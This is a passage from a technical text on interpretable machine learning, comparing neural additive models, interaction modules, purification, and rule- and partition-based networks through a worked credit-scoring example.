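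Other designs address excessive smoothness. *ProtoNAM* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2024) learns a set of representative values, or prototypes, for each feature. Each prototype has its own straight line, and the model blends the lines of nearby prototypes before passing the result to the subnetwork. The blending narrows during training until almost only the nearest prototype counts, which lets the function jump between prototypes. ProtoNAM clearly beat the NAM on an income dataset (AUC 0.927 against 0.910) and had a lower error on California Housing (0.553 against 0.572), but their scores were almost identical on two intensive-care datasets.

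DNAMite sorts each feature's values into bins that contain about the same number of training cases. It learns a list of numbers for each bin, blends this list with those of neighbouring bins, and passes the result to the subnetwork. The developer sets how far the blending reaches, which controls how smooth the curve is. Van Ness and colleagues designed DNAMite to predict the time until an event such as death, and *dnamite* (Van Ness and Udell, 2025) is a software package that extends it to ordinary regression and classification. Missing values get their own bin, so in the intensive-care example the lower risk of unmeasured patients would appear under "missing" rather than as a false drop at 332.

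*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) loosens the additive structure by giving each feature several small predictors and choosing among them according to context. The same feature value can then have different effects in different cases, but a reader can no longer learn a feature's effect from one curve.

### Good predictions with unreliable curves

A model can have a low test error even when its curves are wrong. When Van Ness and colleagues switched off the blending between bins, DNAMite's curves became far too jagged, but its predictions were about as good as before. To check whether a curve is too smooth, a developer can compare it with the same feature's curve from a more flexible additive model, such as one built from trees. If the second curve has extra jumps, the developer can check whether they recur in different samples of the data.

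Curves can also change from one training run to the next, because training starts from random weights. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 NAMs and 100 neural basis models on the California data, changing only the random start. The standard deviation of the curves averaged 0.99 for the NAMs and 0.20 for the neural basis models. The NAM curves varied most where there were few cases. Each NAM subnetwork learns only from its own feature's values, whereas the shared network in a neural basis model learns from all the features. The smaller spread shows that the neural basis curves are more repeatable, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

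### How correlated features trade an effect

Concurvity can make runs disagree even when there are plenty of cases. It is a near-dependence among the functions of different features, which allows an effect to move from one module to another without changing the predictions.

Suppose the lender adds a feature for the total late fees a borrower has paid, and the fee is always $30 per late payment. In the lender's data, 60% of borrowers have no late payments, 30% have one and 10% have two. Training could produce any of these three models:

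| Module | No late payments, $0 in fees | One late payment, $30 | Two late payments, $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, late payments | −0.45 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Model A, fees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, late payments | −0.225 | +0.25 | +0.6 |
| Model B, fees | −0.225 | +0.25 | +0.6 |
| Model C, late payments | +0.45 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Model C, fees | −0.9 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Sum of both modules in each model | −0.45 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

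Every module averages zero, so centring doesn't help to choose between the models. They make the same prediction for every borrower in the data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them. But their explanations conflict. Two late payments count heavily against an applicant under model A, while under model C they count in the applicant's favour and only the fees count against. Requiring the late-payment curve never to fall would exclude model C but not model B.

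The models' predictions also differ once the dependence no longer holds. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example, who has two late payments, persuades the lender to waive the fees. The two modules then add 1.2 in model A, 0.375 in model B and −2.1 in model C. The rest of the applicant's score is −0.7, so the totals are 0.5, −0.325 and −2.8. The lender would still refuse the loan under model A but approve it under the other two.

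Real features rarely determine each other this exactly, but the same thing can happen approximately. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population, where the features are dependent, from concurvity in a sample, where functions of two features coincide only on the training cases. Flexible functions can coincide this way more easily, especially in a small sample. This supports the warning from Zhang and colleagues that NAMs make the problem worse than older additive models do.

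Additive models are attractive partly because a developer can delete a module, but concurvity complicates this too. Agarwal and colleagues found that a NAM trained on the Broward County rearrest data predicted a higher risk for Black defendants, and suggested keeping race in the model during training and then setting its curve to zero. This removes the whole effect of race only if that curve contains all of it. The modules for other features closely related to race may hold part of it.

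### Reducing concurvity, and the limits of doing so

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty to the training error. It is the average strength of the correlation between the outputs of two modules, over all pairs of modules:

R = (2 / (m(m − 1))) · Σ |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here m is the number of features. R is 0 when no two modules' outputs are correlated and 1 when every pair is perfectly correlated. In the lender's example, the two modules are perfectly correlated in models B and C, so the penalty pushes training towards model A or towards a model in which the fees have the whole effect and the late payments have none.

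The penalty does not determine which of these is right. Siems and colleagues simulated a target that depended on only one of two identical features. NAMs trained without the penalty used both features, while those trained with it used an arbitrary one of the two. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of perfect, the NAMs trained with the penalty used the true feature more often.

Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on the California data. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both features had small effects, and each feature's importance varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, barely changed. The penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05, but raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and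 colleagues describe the accuracy as still high, but the increase is far larger than the 1% difference between NAMs and explainable boosting machines on these data in the original NAM paper. They advise plotting error against R for several penalty strengths before choosing one.

Feature dropout has the opposite effect. Agarwal and colleagues use it to spread an effect across correlated features, as in model B, because each module has to compensate when another is missing. Neither setting reveals how the effect is really divided. A developer who uses either should report it, because it partly determines which features appear to matter.

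Another option is to remove redundant features. Van Ness and Udell multiply each module by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, and penalize the sum of the gates so that the gates on unneeded modules close. The package also trains models on several splits of the data and draws error bars around the averaged curves. The average alone can hide disagreement between models. In the lender's example, averaging models A and C gives a flat curve for late payments, although neither model's own curve is flat.

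Zhang and colleagues show that a small set of features may not be the only one that predicts well. They simulated seven features and a target that depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, where feature 5 was almost exactly the square of feature 3. NAMs had an average error of 0.528 with features 1, 5 and 6, and 0.539 with features 1, 3 and 6. Both errors varied by about 0.01 between runs, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the true set.

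Zhang and colleagues also show that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. In one simulation, a stronger penalty made the curves of two features less correlated but left a nonlinear dependence between them. The test was hard because the target included an interaction that no NAM with single-feature modules can represent. They suggest trying penalties that also measure nonlinear dependence.

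How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Zhang and colleagues think a single, stable set of curves may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need the model to behave predictably. For learning about the world, they recommend giving experts several models that fit about equally well. A credit officer who saw models A, B and C side by side would know that the late payments cause the fees, and could tell the developer to leave the fees out.

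## Adding interactions while keeping the modules readable

If late payments are a worse sign in heavily indebted borrowers, a model made only of single-feature modules can learn only their average effect. It understates how bad a sign they are for those borrowers and overstates it for everyone else, and more flexible curves don't help. A simulation in *Neural Additive Experts* shows how much this averaging can hide. One feature's effect followed a wave, and a second feature, equally likely to be −1 or 1, determined whether the wave was flipped. The two waves cancelled on average, so a NAM learned a nearly straight line.

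Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used for the score. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the product x₁x₂, whose logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, has no interaction. Similarly, the lender's model is additive in log-odds but not in probability.

The usual remedy is to add a module for a chosen pair of features:

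F = −2.0 + f_D + f_L + f_Y + f_DL

Suppose f_DL is +0.6 for a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and 2 late payments. The applicant's score rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and the probability of default rises from about 62% to 75%. The new module has only two inputs, so a heat map can still show all of it. The explanation gains one line, "debt and late payments together, +0.6", whereas Shapley values would normally split the 0.6 equally between the two features.

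The pair module can also change the decision when the applicant proves that one late payment never happened. Without the module, the corrected score was −0.2 and the applicant qualified. If f_DL is +0.3 for a ratio of 45% and one late payment, the corrected score is 0.1 and the lender still refuses. Interactions also make it harder to prove that a few features are enough to determine a decision, because the worst value of one feature can depend on the value of another.

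### How GAMI-Net chooses its pairs

A model with m features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the lender's model has 3, but a model with 100 features has 4,950. That is too many heat maps to study, and many would show only noise. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) describes a network that selects its modules during training. Each module is a small network with one or two inputs and, by default, five hidden layers of 40 neurons.

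1. Train and prune the single-feature modules. The algorithm trains them together, centres them and ranks them by how much their outputs vary. It then adds them to the constant one at a time, in that order, and records the error on validation cases. It keeps the smallest number of modules that brings the error within 1% of the lowest value.
2. Rank the candidate pairs. A procedure called FAST takes the residuals, which are what the single-feature modules leave unexplained. For each pair, it cuts both features' ranges in two and fits one constant in each of the four resulting quadrants. The pairs that explain the residuals best go through to the next step, up to a default maximum of 20.
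3. Fit and prune the pair modules. The single-feature modules stay fixed while the pair modules train on what is left, and the 1% rule again decides how many to keep.
4. Fine-tune everything. The algorithm retrains all the surviving modules together, which corrects for the pruning and lets the single-feature modules adjust to the pairs.

Three constraints keep the result readable. The first is sparsity, which the pruning enforces. The measure of a module's importance is its variance over the n training cases:

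D(hⱼ) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ hⱼ(xⱼ)²

The formula for a pair module is the same, and dividing each D by the total gives every module's share of the explained variation.

Weak heredity allows a pair (j, k) only if the first pruning kept hⱼ or hₖ (strong heredity would require both). The weak rule shortens the search but could exclude a real interaction. For example, if the output is the exclusive or of two features and all four input combinations are equally common, neither feature predicts the output alone, so the algorithm could prune both modules and never consider the pair. Yang and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy when they dropped the rule, though none of their datasets was designed to contain such a case.

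Marginal clarity discourages a pair module from repeating what its parent modules already express. The training error includes a penalty on their overlap:

Ω(hⱼ, fⱼₖ) = |(1/n) · Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) · fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)|

On data about which bank customers open a term deposit, raising the strength of this penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the total overlap from 1.51 to 0.03, while the AUC stayed at 0.933. At a strength of 1, the AUC fell below 0.92. A developer can therefore get most of the separation with almost no loss of AUC, but has to watch the validation error when raising the penalty.

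The table compares GAMI-Net with three other models from the same paper. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) included 20 feature pairs, and the spline model had only smooth single-feature curves.

| Dataset | GAMI-Net | EBM | Additive splines | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data (RMSE) | 1.044 | 1.799 | 2.450 | 1.634 |
| Bank deposits (AUC) | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| Hourly bike rentals (RMSE) | 53.7 | 57.5 | 100.2 | 42.3 |

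In the simulated data, noise made an error much below 1 impossible, and only 6 of the 100 features affected the target. GAMI-Net kept modules for exactly those six and for the two pairs that truly interacted. However, the target was a smooth function, which suits neural modules better than trees. On the bike data, GAMI-Net's error was about half that of the spline model but 27% higher than XGBoost's. It kept 9 single-feature modules and all 20 pairs, so a reader would have to study 29 charts. Across 20 further datasets, neither GAMI-Net nor the EBM was consistently better.

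### The explainable boosting machine

The EBM is the tree-based counterpart of GAMI-Net. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a fast implementation of GA2M, a 2013 algorithm for generalized additive models with pairwise interactions. It uses boosting, which adds many small trees that each correct a little of the remaining error. At first, each tree uses only one feature, and the algorithm cycles through the features in such small steps that their order doesn't matter. Caruana (2020), one of the EBM's developers, explains that the algorithm then freezes the single-feature modules and ranks pairs of features on the residuals with FAST. The user decides how many pairs to add, and boosting fits them.

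The finished modules are lookup tables, so the model predicts by looking up one number per module and adding them. The curves have steps, which can follow real thresholds but can also appear for no clear reason. On the bank data, Yang and colleagues found that the EBM's curve for age fluctuated sharply above 80. An EBM keeps a module for every feature and adds ten feature pairs by default, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). It can include three-feature effects, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the global charts leave these out.

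Freezing the single-feature modules causes trouble when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, their product looks much like x₁², so a single-feature module absorbs part of the interaction before the pairs are fitted. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, measured the damage on simulated data with 45 true pairs. With 50,000 cases and uncorrelated features, the mean squared error was 0.297 for GAMI-Net and 0.320 for the EBM, where noise set a minimum of 0.25. With a correlation of 0.5 between features, GAMI-Net's error was 0.290 and the EBM's was 0.891. GAMI-Net's final fine-tuning can undo the mistake. (Two of GAMI-Net's three developers also worked on this comparison.)

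Both models can miss pairs, because both rely on FAST. In another simulation with correlated features, each missed two of the four true pairs. The missed pairs had wave-shaped effects, which FAST's four constants cannot represent. On a million mortgage records, the EBM's ranking also missed an interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score. Hu and colleagues found it with their own ranking method and considered it plausible based on experience with such loans. A missing heat map is therefore weak evidence that two features don't interact. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) also points out that the pairs an EBM selects do not necessarily make sense to an expert.

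### One set of predictions, several explanations

Pair modules create a problem like the one concurvity causes between single features. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that adding an interaction can change a feature's own contribution, even when the features are independent and the predictions stay the same.

Suppose a simpler lender records only whether a borrower has high debt and whether there are any late payments, and that a quarter of borrowers fall into each of the four groups. Together, the two features add these amounts to the score:

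| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0 | 0 |
| High debt | 0 | +2.4 |

At least three sets of modules produce this table:

| Part of the model | Pair only | Large single effects | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Debt module, high / low | 0 / 0 | +2.4 / 0 | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| Late-payment module, some / none | 0 / 0 | +2.4 / 0 | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| Pair module, both problems | +2.4 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
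| Pair module, only one problem | 0 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Pair module, neither problem | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

High debt has no effect of its own in the "pair only" version, but in the version with large single effects it adds 2.4, and its combination with late payments lowers the score. An applicant could receive either explanation for the same decision. Lengerich and colleagues use tables like these to show that "and" and "or" contain the same interaction, exclusive or, combined with different single-feature effects.

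The functional ANOVA splits a function into single-feature effects, pair effects and so on. It requires every row and column of a pair module to average zero over the data, so the module contains only what single-feature modules cannot express. Purification rearranges a finished model to meet this condition without changing its predictions.

In the "pair only" version, the high-debt row averages 1.2. Moving that amount to the debt module leaves −1.2 and +1.2 in the row. The columns now average −0.6 and +0.6. Moving these amounts to the late-payment module leaves the purified pair module. Finally, the debt module's average of 0.6 moves to the constant. When the groups differ in size, the algorithm may have to repeat the row and column steps, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

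Purification changed the interpretation of some models trained on real data. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the pair module for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification but not after. In a GA2M predicting deaths in intensive care, the curve for age barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed substantially, so fitting the single-feature modules first had not fully separated them from the pair modules. Hu and colleagues noted in 2023 that EBMs did not include a purification step. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the EBM software moved its purification function from a research folder to its general utilities in June 2024.

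GAMI-Net's clarity penalty is weaker than purification. Purification removes from a pair module everything that any single-feature curve could express, while the penalty compares the module only with the parent curves the network has learned. In the "pair only" version above, both parent modules are zero, so the overlap Ω is also zero, even though the pair module contains all of the single-feature effects. Training the single-feature modules first makes this extreme case unlikely.

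The purified version also depends on who is in the data. If half of the borrowers had high debt but only 10% had late payments, independently of their debt, purification would give high debt a contribution of +0.12 instead of +0.6. Late payments and the combination would each contribute +1.08. The score of a borrower with both problems would still rise by 2.4. A lender that purifies its model should therefore report which population it used and expect the explanations to change if it recalculates them for new customers.

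### Letting context choose among modules

Pair modules multiply the charts. To understand one feature, a reader may need its own curve and several heat maps. The design in *Neural Additive Experts* keeps one contribution per feature, which it computes from that feature's small predictors, or experts (four in the main experiments). A gate looks at all the features and gives each expert a weight rᵢₖ, and the weights for one feature add up to 1. The contribution of feature i is the weighted average of its experts' outputs:

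oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ · gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

The model adds these contributions and a constant. In the lender's case, the experts for two late payments might output values from +0.8 to +1.8, and the gate could select +1.8 for an applicant with heavy debts. The late-payment contribution would then include the +0.6 interaction. A chart can show the highest and lowest expert outputs for every feature value, and the other features cannot move the contribution outside those bounds.

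A penalty on the differences between a feature's experts controls how much context matters. *Neural Additive Experts* measures additivity as the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over all features. On the California data, stronger penalties gave these results:

| Penalty strength | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
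| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

At the recommended strength of 0.1, the error was far below the NAM's 0.572, clearly below the 0.492 of an EBM with pairs, and close to XGBoost's 0.443. Training was also much faster than for a neural model with every possible pair, taking 43 seconds instead of 19 minutes with 128 features.

The more accurate model is harder to interpret. An additivity of 0.562 means that a feature's own value explains, on average, 56% of the variance in its contribution. The bounds show the range of a contribution, but where it falls in that range for a particular applicant depends on the gate, which mixes all the features. The split between modules is also not unique, since the debt module could include the 0.6 just as well as the late-payment module. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but an applicant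 who sees "+1.8 for late payments" would not learn that debt accounts for part of it.

### Measuring how additive a network is

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, starts from an ordinary dense network and measures how far it is from being additive. The test takes two cases, x and z, and exchanges their values of one feature, i:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with zᵢ) − f(z with xᵢ) + f(z)

In an additive model, every module's output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so Qᵢ is zero. Di Cecco also proves that if Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of possible inputs, the function must be additive. For the simpler lender, x could be a borrower with both problems and z one with neither. Swapping their late payments gives 2.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.4. The test uses only predictions, so the result is the same for all three sets of modules in the earlier table.

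A network whose neurons set negative sums to zero computes a function made of linear pieces. Exchanging whole values detects interactions across the boundaries between these pieces. The mixed derivative, a more obvious test, measures how the slope in one feature changes as another feature changes. It is zero almost everywhere in such a network, even when the features interact, because the slope is constant within each piece.

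Adding a penalty to the training error, equal to λ times the average of Qᵢ², pushes the network towards additivity. On the California data, λ = 0.1 removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction the network had learned was therefore unnecessary for its predictions. Removing nearly all the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On some small datasets, the penalty reduced the error. On data from 303 heart patients, λ = 1 reduced the cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, from 0.642 to 0.354.

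Tracking Qᵢ² for each feature during training shows which features' interactions persist. Latitude and longitude had the largest values at first, but the penalty reduced them more than a thousandfold. Average household occupancy had the smallest value, but it shrank only sixfold and ended up among the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final interaction averaged 0.25. Di Cecco concludes that the size of an interaction in an unrestricted network poorly predicts which pairs a readable model needs. This evidence is about features, not specific pairs, so it isn't a direct test of FAST.

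A penalized network is still dense. With λ = 1, it kept between 2% and 26% of the original interaction on six datasets. The remaining interaction is spread over combinations of any number of features, so no set of heat maps can display it. Curves drawn from such a network are approximations, though with a measured error. The penalty also applies only to values drawn from the data, so features may still interact strongly in predictions for unusual applicants.

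Developers should decide how much interaction is acceptable before choosing λ, rather than choosing it by accuracy alone. When Di Cecco used accuracy alone on the California data, the selected λ was about 0.06, and the network lost much of its additivity. If no interaction is acceptable, the developer can train with a strong penalty, cut the connections between features, and retrain briefly. On the California data, this gave an exactly additive network with an error of 0.395, about the same as the 0.388 of a NAM trained from scratch.

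## Dividing the inputs into partitions with rules

A developer can express an interaction by dividing the inputs into partitions and fitting a simple model in each, instead of adding a pair module. An IF-THEN rule assigns each case to a partition. Analysts often make these divisions by hand, according to Sudjianto and Zhang, while decision trees and some neural networks learn them from data.

### A credit model with two partitions

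Suppose the lender replaces its curves with two rules, where D is the debt-to-income ratio in percent and L is the number of late payments:

- IF the credit history is under 5 years, THEN F = −1.6 + 0.02D + 0.6L
- OTHERWISE, F = −2.4 + 0.02D + 0.3L

The applicant has a ratio of 45%, 2 late payments and 3 years of history, so the first rule applies. The score is −1.6 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 0.5, and the lender refuses the loan as before. But the lender can now state an interaction in words: each late payment counts twice as much against borrowers with less than 5 years of history.

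The drawback is that scores jump at the boundary. The table shows the scores of borrowers with a 45% ratio just before and just after their history reaches 5 years.

| Late payments | Just under 5 years | 5 years | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 (33%) | −1.5 (18%) | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.1 (48%) | −1.2 (23%) | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 (62%) | −0.9 (29%) | 1.4 |

For an applicant with two late payments, the day they reach the 5-year threshold changes the decision from refusal to approval and more than halves the estimated probability of default, while the two years before that day make no difference. The lender would have to justify the threshold to anyone who just missed it.

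If the boundary depends only on credit history and the local models are linear, no choice of coefficients can remove the jump and keep the interaction. For the score to be continuous, both formulas would have to produce the same score at exactly 5 years for every combination of debts and late payments. They would therefore need the same coefficient for late payments, which would remove the interaction.

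### UMNAI's explainable neural network

UMNAI, a company based in Malta, has patented a neural network built from partitions and local models. Dalli and Pirrone (2021), in *Architecture for an Explainable Neural Network*, call it an XNN, although it is a different design from the xNN of 2018. It has two parts that process the same inputs:

1. The conditional network selects the partition. One layer tests single conditions, such as "history under 5 years", and the next joins conditions with AND where a rule needs several. The result is a switch for each partition, which is 1 if the partition applies and 0 if it does not.
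2. The prediction network calculates a value for every partition. It can first transform the features, for example by squaring or multiplying them, and then applies each partition's coefficients.
3. A further layer multiplies each value by its switch and combines the results. For a yes-or-no outcome, a final function converts the score into a probability.

For the lender's applicant, the switches are 1 and 0 and the values are 0.5 and −0.9. The network calculates 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.9) = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%.

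The network calculates the score from the selected rule and its coefficients, so it can output them as the explanation in the same forward pass. Many post-hoc methods have to run the network again on altered inputs. This advantage comes from the network's structure, and additive networks have it too.

The patent's main example has two features, x and y, and four partitions: x up to 10; x from 10 to 20; x above 20 with y up to 15; and x above 20 with y above 15. Each local model has six coefficients, including one for xy, so the whole model has 24. The xy term makes the effect of x depend on y even within a partition, so a reader can't interpret the coefficient of x on its own.

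Partitions may also overlap, in which case a priority function can choose one of them or an aggregation function can combine their results. Suppose the lender adds a rule for ratios above 40% and gives it priority. The applicant satisfies both conditions, but only the new rule applies. The short-history rule now covers only applicants with a history under 5 years and a ratio of 40% or less, so an explanation of it that leaves out the ratio would be wrong.

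Combining partitions can smooth the jump. If the lender gradually shifted the weight from the first formula to the second between 4 and 6 years, an applicant with 5 years of history would get the average of 0.5 and −0.9, which is −0.2. But the explanation would then need both formulas and their weights.

A separate procedure, such as clustering, finds the initial partitions. Developers can then lock them or let training adjust them, so a lender could lock a boundary that its credit policy requires. The procedure can also find partitions by querying an existing black box. The resulting rules would accurately describe the new network, but not necessarily the black box it imitates.

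UMNAI's *Architecture for a hardware based explainable neural network*, a later patent, describes the same design implemented in circuits. Developers can write the network's structure and weights as IF-THEN rules or in standard logical forms, such as groups of conditions joined by AND, with the groups joined by OR. They can also merge the two networks into one that gives the same results faster, though UMNAI warns that the merged network may be harder to train.

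Dalli and Pirrone describe the network as "fully interpretable without sacrificing model performance" and as the first fully "white-box" neural network. They say "initial experimental results" support advantages in performance and training speed, but give no datasets or scores for these results. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a patent is not evidence that an invention predicts well.

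An XNN's readability also depends on what its developer puts into it. The patent allows smaller neural networks, fractal transforms and deep components inside the prediction network. According to the patent, high-degree polynomials can be uninterpretable, and more complex data usually need more partitions.

### The partitions inside an ordinary ReLU network

Some black-box networks already divide their inputs into partitions, each with its own linear model. A ReLU network has one linear formula for each combination of hidden neurons that are on (passing a positive sum forward) and off (outputting zero). *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) presents Aletheia, a toolkit that records which neurons are on for each training case and calculates the matching formula.

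The exclusive-or network described earlier is small enough to unwrap by hand. Its second neuron is off when x₁ + x₂ is 1 or less, and the output is then x₁ + x₂. Otherwise the neuron is on, and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. The two formulas agree at the boundary, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the output doesn't jump. This continuity is an advantage over the lender's rules. Sudjianto and Zhang give sparse ReLU networks three stars for global smoothness but single-index model trees only one. However, the boundary depends on both features, so it is harder to put into words than "history under 5 years".

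An analyst applies Aletheia after training, but the formulas are exact. They can still be useless as an explanation if there are too many. A toy network with six hidden neurons has 22 regions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons each on about 7,900 cases from FICO credit data with 35 features, and these cases fell into 7,423 regions. A full list of the formulas would contain about 267,000 coefficients and constants. The condition for each region could involve up to 160 inequalities, one per hidden neuron.

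Most of those formulas also had little support in the data. 98.2% of the regions contained either a single training case or cases that all had the same outcome. The coefficients correctly describe what the network does in those regions, but they are poor evidence of how borrowers behave.

The formulas can help check whether the score ever falls as a feature increases, which is otherwise difficult in a dense network. The score never falls if the feature's coefficient is positive in every region. But Aletheia lists only regions that contain training cases, so an unusual applicant could still be in an unlisted region where the coefficient is negative.

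To shorten the list, the toolkit merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas, adds small regions to larger ones, and fits a new linear model to each group. On the FICO data, this left a single region, so an ordinary logistic regression was enough. The average AUC over 100 repetitions rose from 0.800 before merging to 0.805 after. Merging worked less well where the true pattern was strongly curved. On artificial data in which one class forms a circle inside the other, the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

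Sudjianto and colleagues also tested the method on home loans, using a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. Merging reduced its 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. About 85% of the loans were in a mixed group, where the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the property's value mattered most. In a high-risk group, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In a low-risk group, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. The low-risk group had only 219 loans and about 32 defaults, which is little data for a model with 55 possible features.

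The three formulas are easy to compare, but they no longer describe the original network, because the toolkit refitted them after merging. The merged model still uses the original network to decide which formula applies, so an applicant could receive a readable formula but no clear explanation of why it applies to them. Replacing the whole model with a small network of three hidden neurons gave an AUC of 0.837, but several linear models can then affect one case at once.

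A developer can also limit the number of regions during training. When Sudjianto and Zhang trained a network on the circle data with a penalty on large weights, it had little more than ten non-trivial regions, compared with 530 in the network that Sudjianto and colleagues trained on the same kind of data.

### Growing the partitions as a tree

A model tree is a decision tree with a small model at the end of each branch, so its partitions are explicit from the start. The lender's two rules form a model tree with one split.

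In a single-index model tree, or SIMTree, each of these small models calculates one weighted sum of the features and passes it through a curve. The model for short histories could apply a curve to 0.02D + 0.6L, so that the risk levels off for borrowers with very heavy debts and many late payments. The patent *Systems and methods for generating a single-index model tree* (2023) describes how to grow the tree. The algorithm first selects the features it may split on. At each level, it then uses quick estimates of the single-index models to choose the best feature and split point for every branch, until the tree reaches a preset maximum depth.

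Flexible local models can reduce the number of splits a tree needs. According to Sudjianto and Zhang, these models improve predictions while staying reasonably interpretable. But the reader has to understand a weighted sum and a curve for each branch. Since each branch has its own curve, scores can still jump at the boundaries between branches.

Each split can also use several features, as in a ReLU network. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) describes a fast way to find such splits and proves that the resulting trees can approximate a very wide class of functions. In its tests, these trees matched or outperformed other single trees and were more compact. However, a tree with fewer branches isn't necessarily easier to explain if each condition is a weighted sum of features.

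### Networks that can be read as logical rules

In other networks, the rules themselves produce the decision, without a separate formula for each partition. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, introduce a layer called TELL, whose weights must all be positive. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, where the answer is yes if the following sum is positive:

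5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5

Feature x₁ alone exceeds the threshold, because 5 is more than 2.5. Features x₂ and x₃ exceed it only together. The rule is therefore "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)". Positive weights make the search for rules easier, because adding a feature to a combination that already exceeds the threshold cannot bring it back below.

The rule matches the layer's decisions exactly but leaves out their strength. The layer outputs 0.99 when x₁ and x₃ are true (a sum of 4.5) and 0.82 when x₂ and x₃ are true (a sum of 1.5), but the rule gives "yes" for both. The rule can also become very long. If a layer with 20 equal weights requires any ten features to be true, a list of the minimal combinations has 184,756 entries, although "at least ten of the twenty" would be much shorter. Ragno and colleagues report agreement between the models' outputs and the extracted rules, which supports the method's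 fidelity but doesn't show that people can follow the rules.

In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025) build every neuron as an AND or an OR that accepts partial truth. When all weights are 1, an AND starts at 1 and subtracts how far each input falls below 1, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An OR adds the inputs and limits the result to 1. Whenever training stops improving, the algorithm removes weak conditions and tries others.

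To explain a prediction, the software drops the alternatives that are false for that case and combines the rest into a single list of conditions. On 22 datasets, these explanations averaged 14.8 conditions, compared with 21.3 features for explanations from NAMs. The networks had about 1,000 parameters, while the NAMs had 861,000.

However, the NAMs predicted better on 20 datasets, equally well on two and worse on none. Carrow and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly because a statistical test showed no significant difference, but the test didn't account for both models having run on the same datasets.

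The explanations can also be hard to use. In one example, the network predicts that a house in California costs more than the median, and the explanation lists eight conditions. Two of them, on the average number of bedrooms and the average occupancy, also appear unchanged in the explanation for a house predicted to cost less. The list does not show which conditions account for the different predictions. Carrow and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

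Truth-table networks keep each block small enough that it can always be converted into an exact rule. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) describes blocks with at most nine yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Software can try every combination of inputs (at most 2⁹ = 512) and convert the results into a rule, however complicated the block is inside. The final layer adds up points from the rules that are true.

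The software then shortens the rules by ignoring impossible combinations, such as a person born in both the US and the UK. It also removes rules that nearly duplicate others, which can change predictions. On an income dataset, these steps together lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%. The explanation is therefore exact only if the shortened rules are also used to make the predictions.

One small model of the same data had a rule that treated birth in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua as evidence against a high income. Benamira and colleagues point out that a model with this rule would probably perform badly in South America. They also raised the accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6% by editing some of the rules and adding one of their own.

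More accurate versions can be far too large to read. The table compares rule models on FICO's home-equity loan data. Total size is the combined length of all the rules.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truth-table model | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
| Small truth-table model | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |
| Generalized linear rule model | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |
| Decision tree | 70.9% | 70 | 9,522 |

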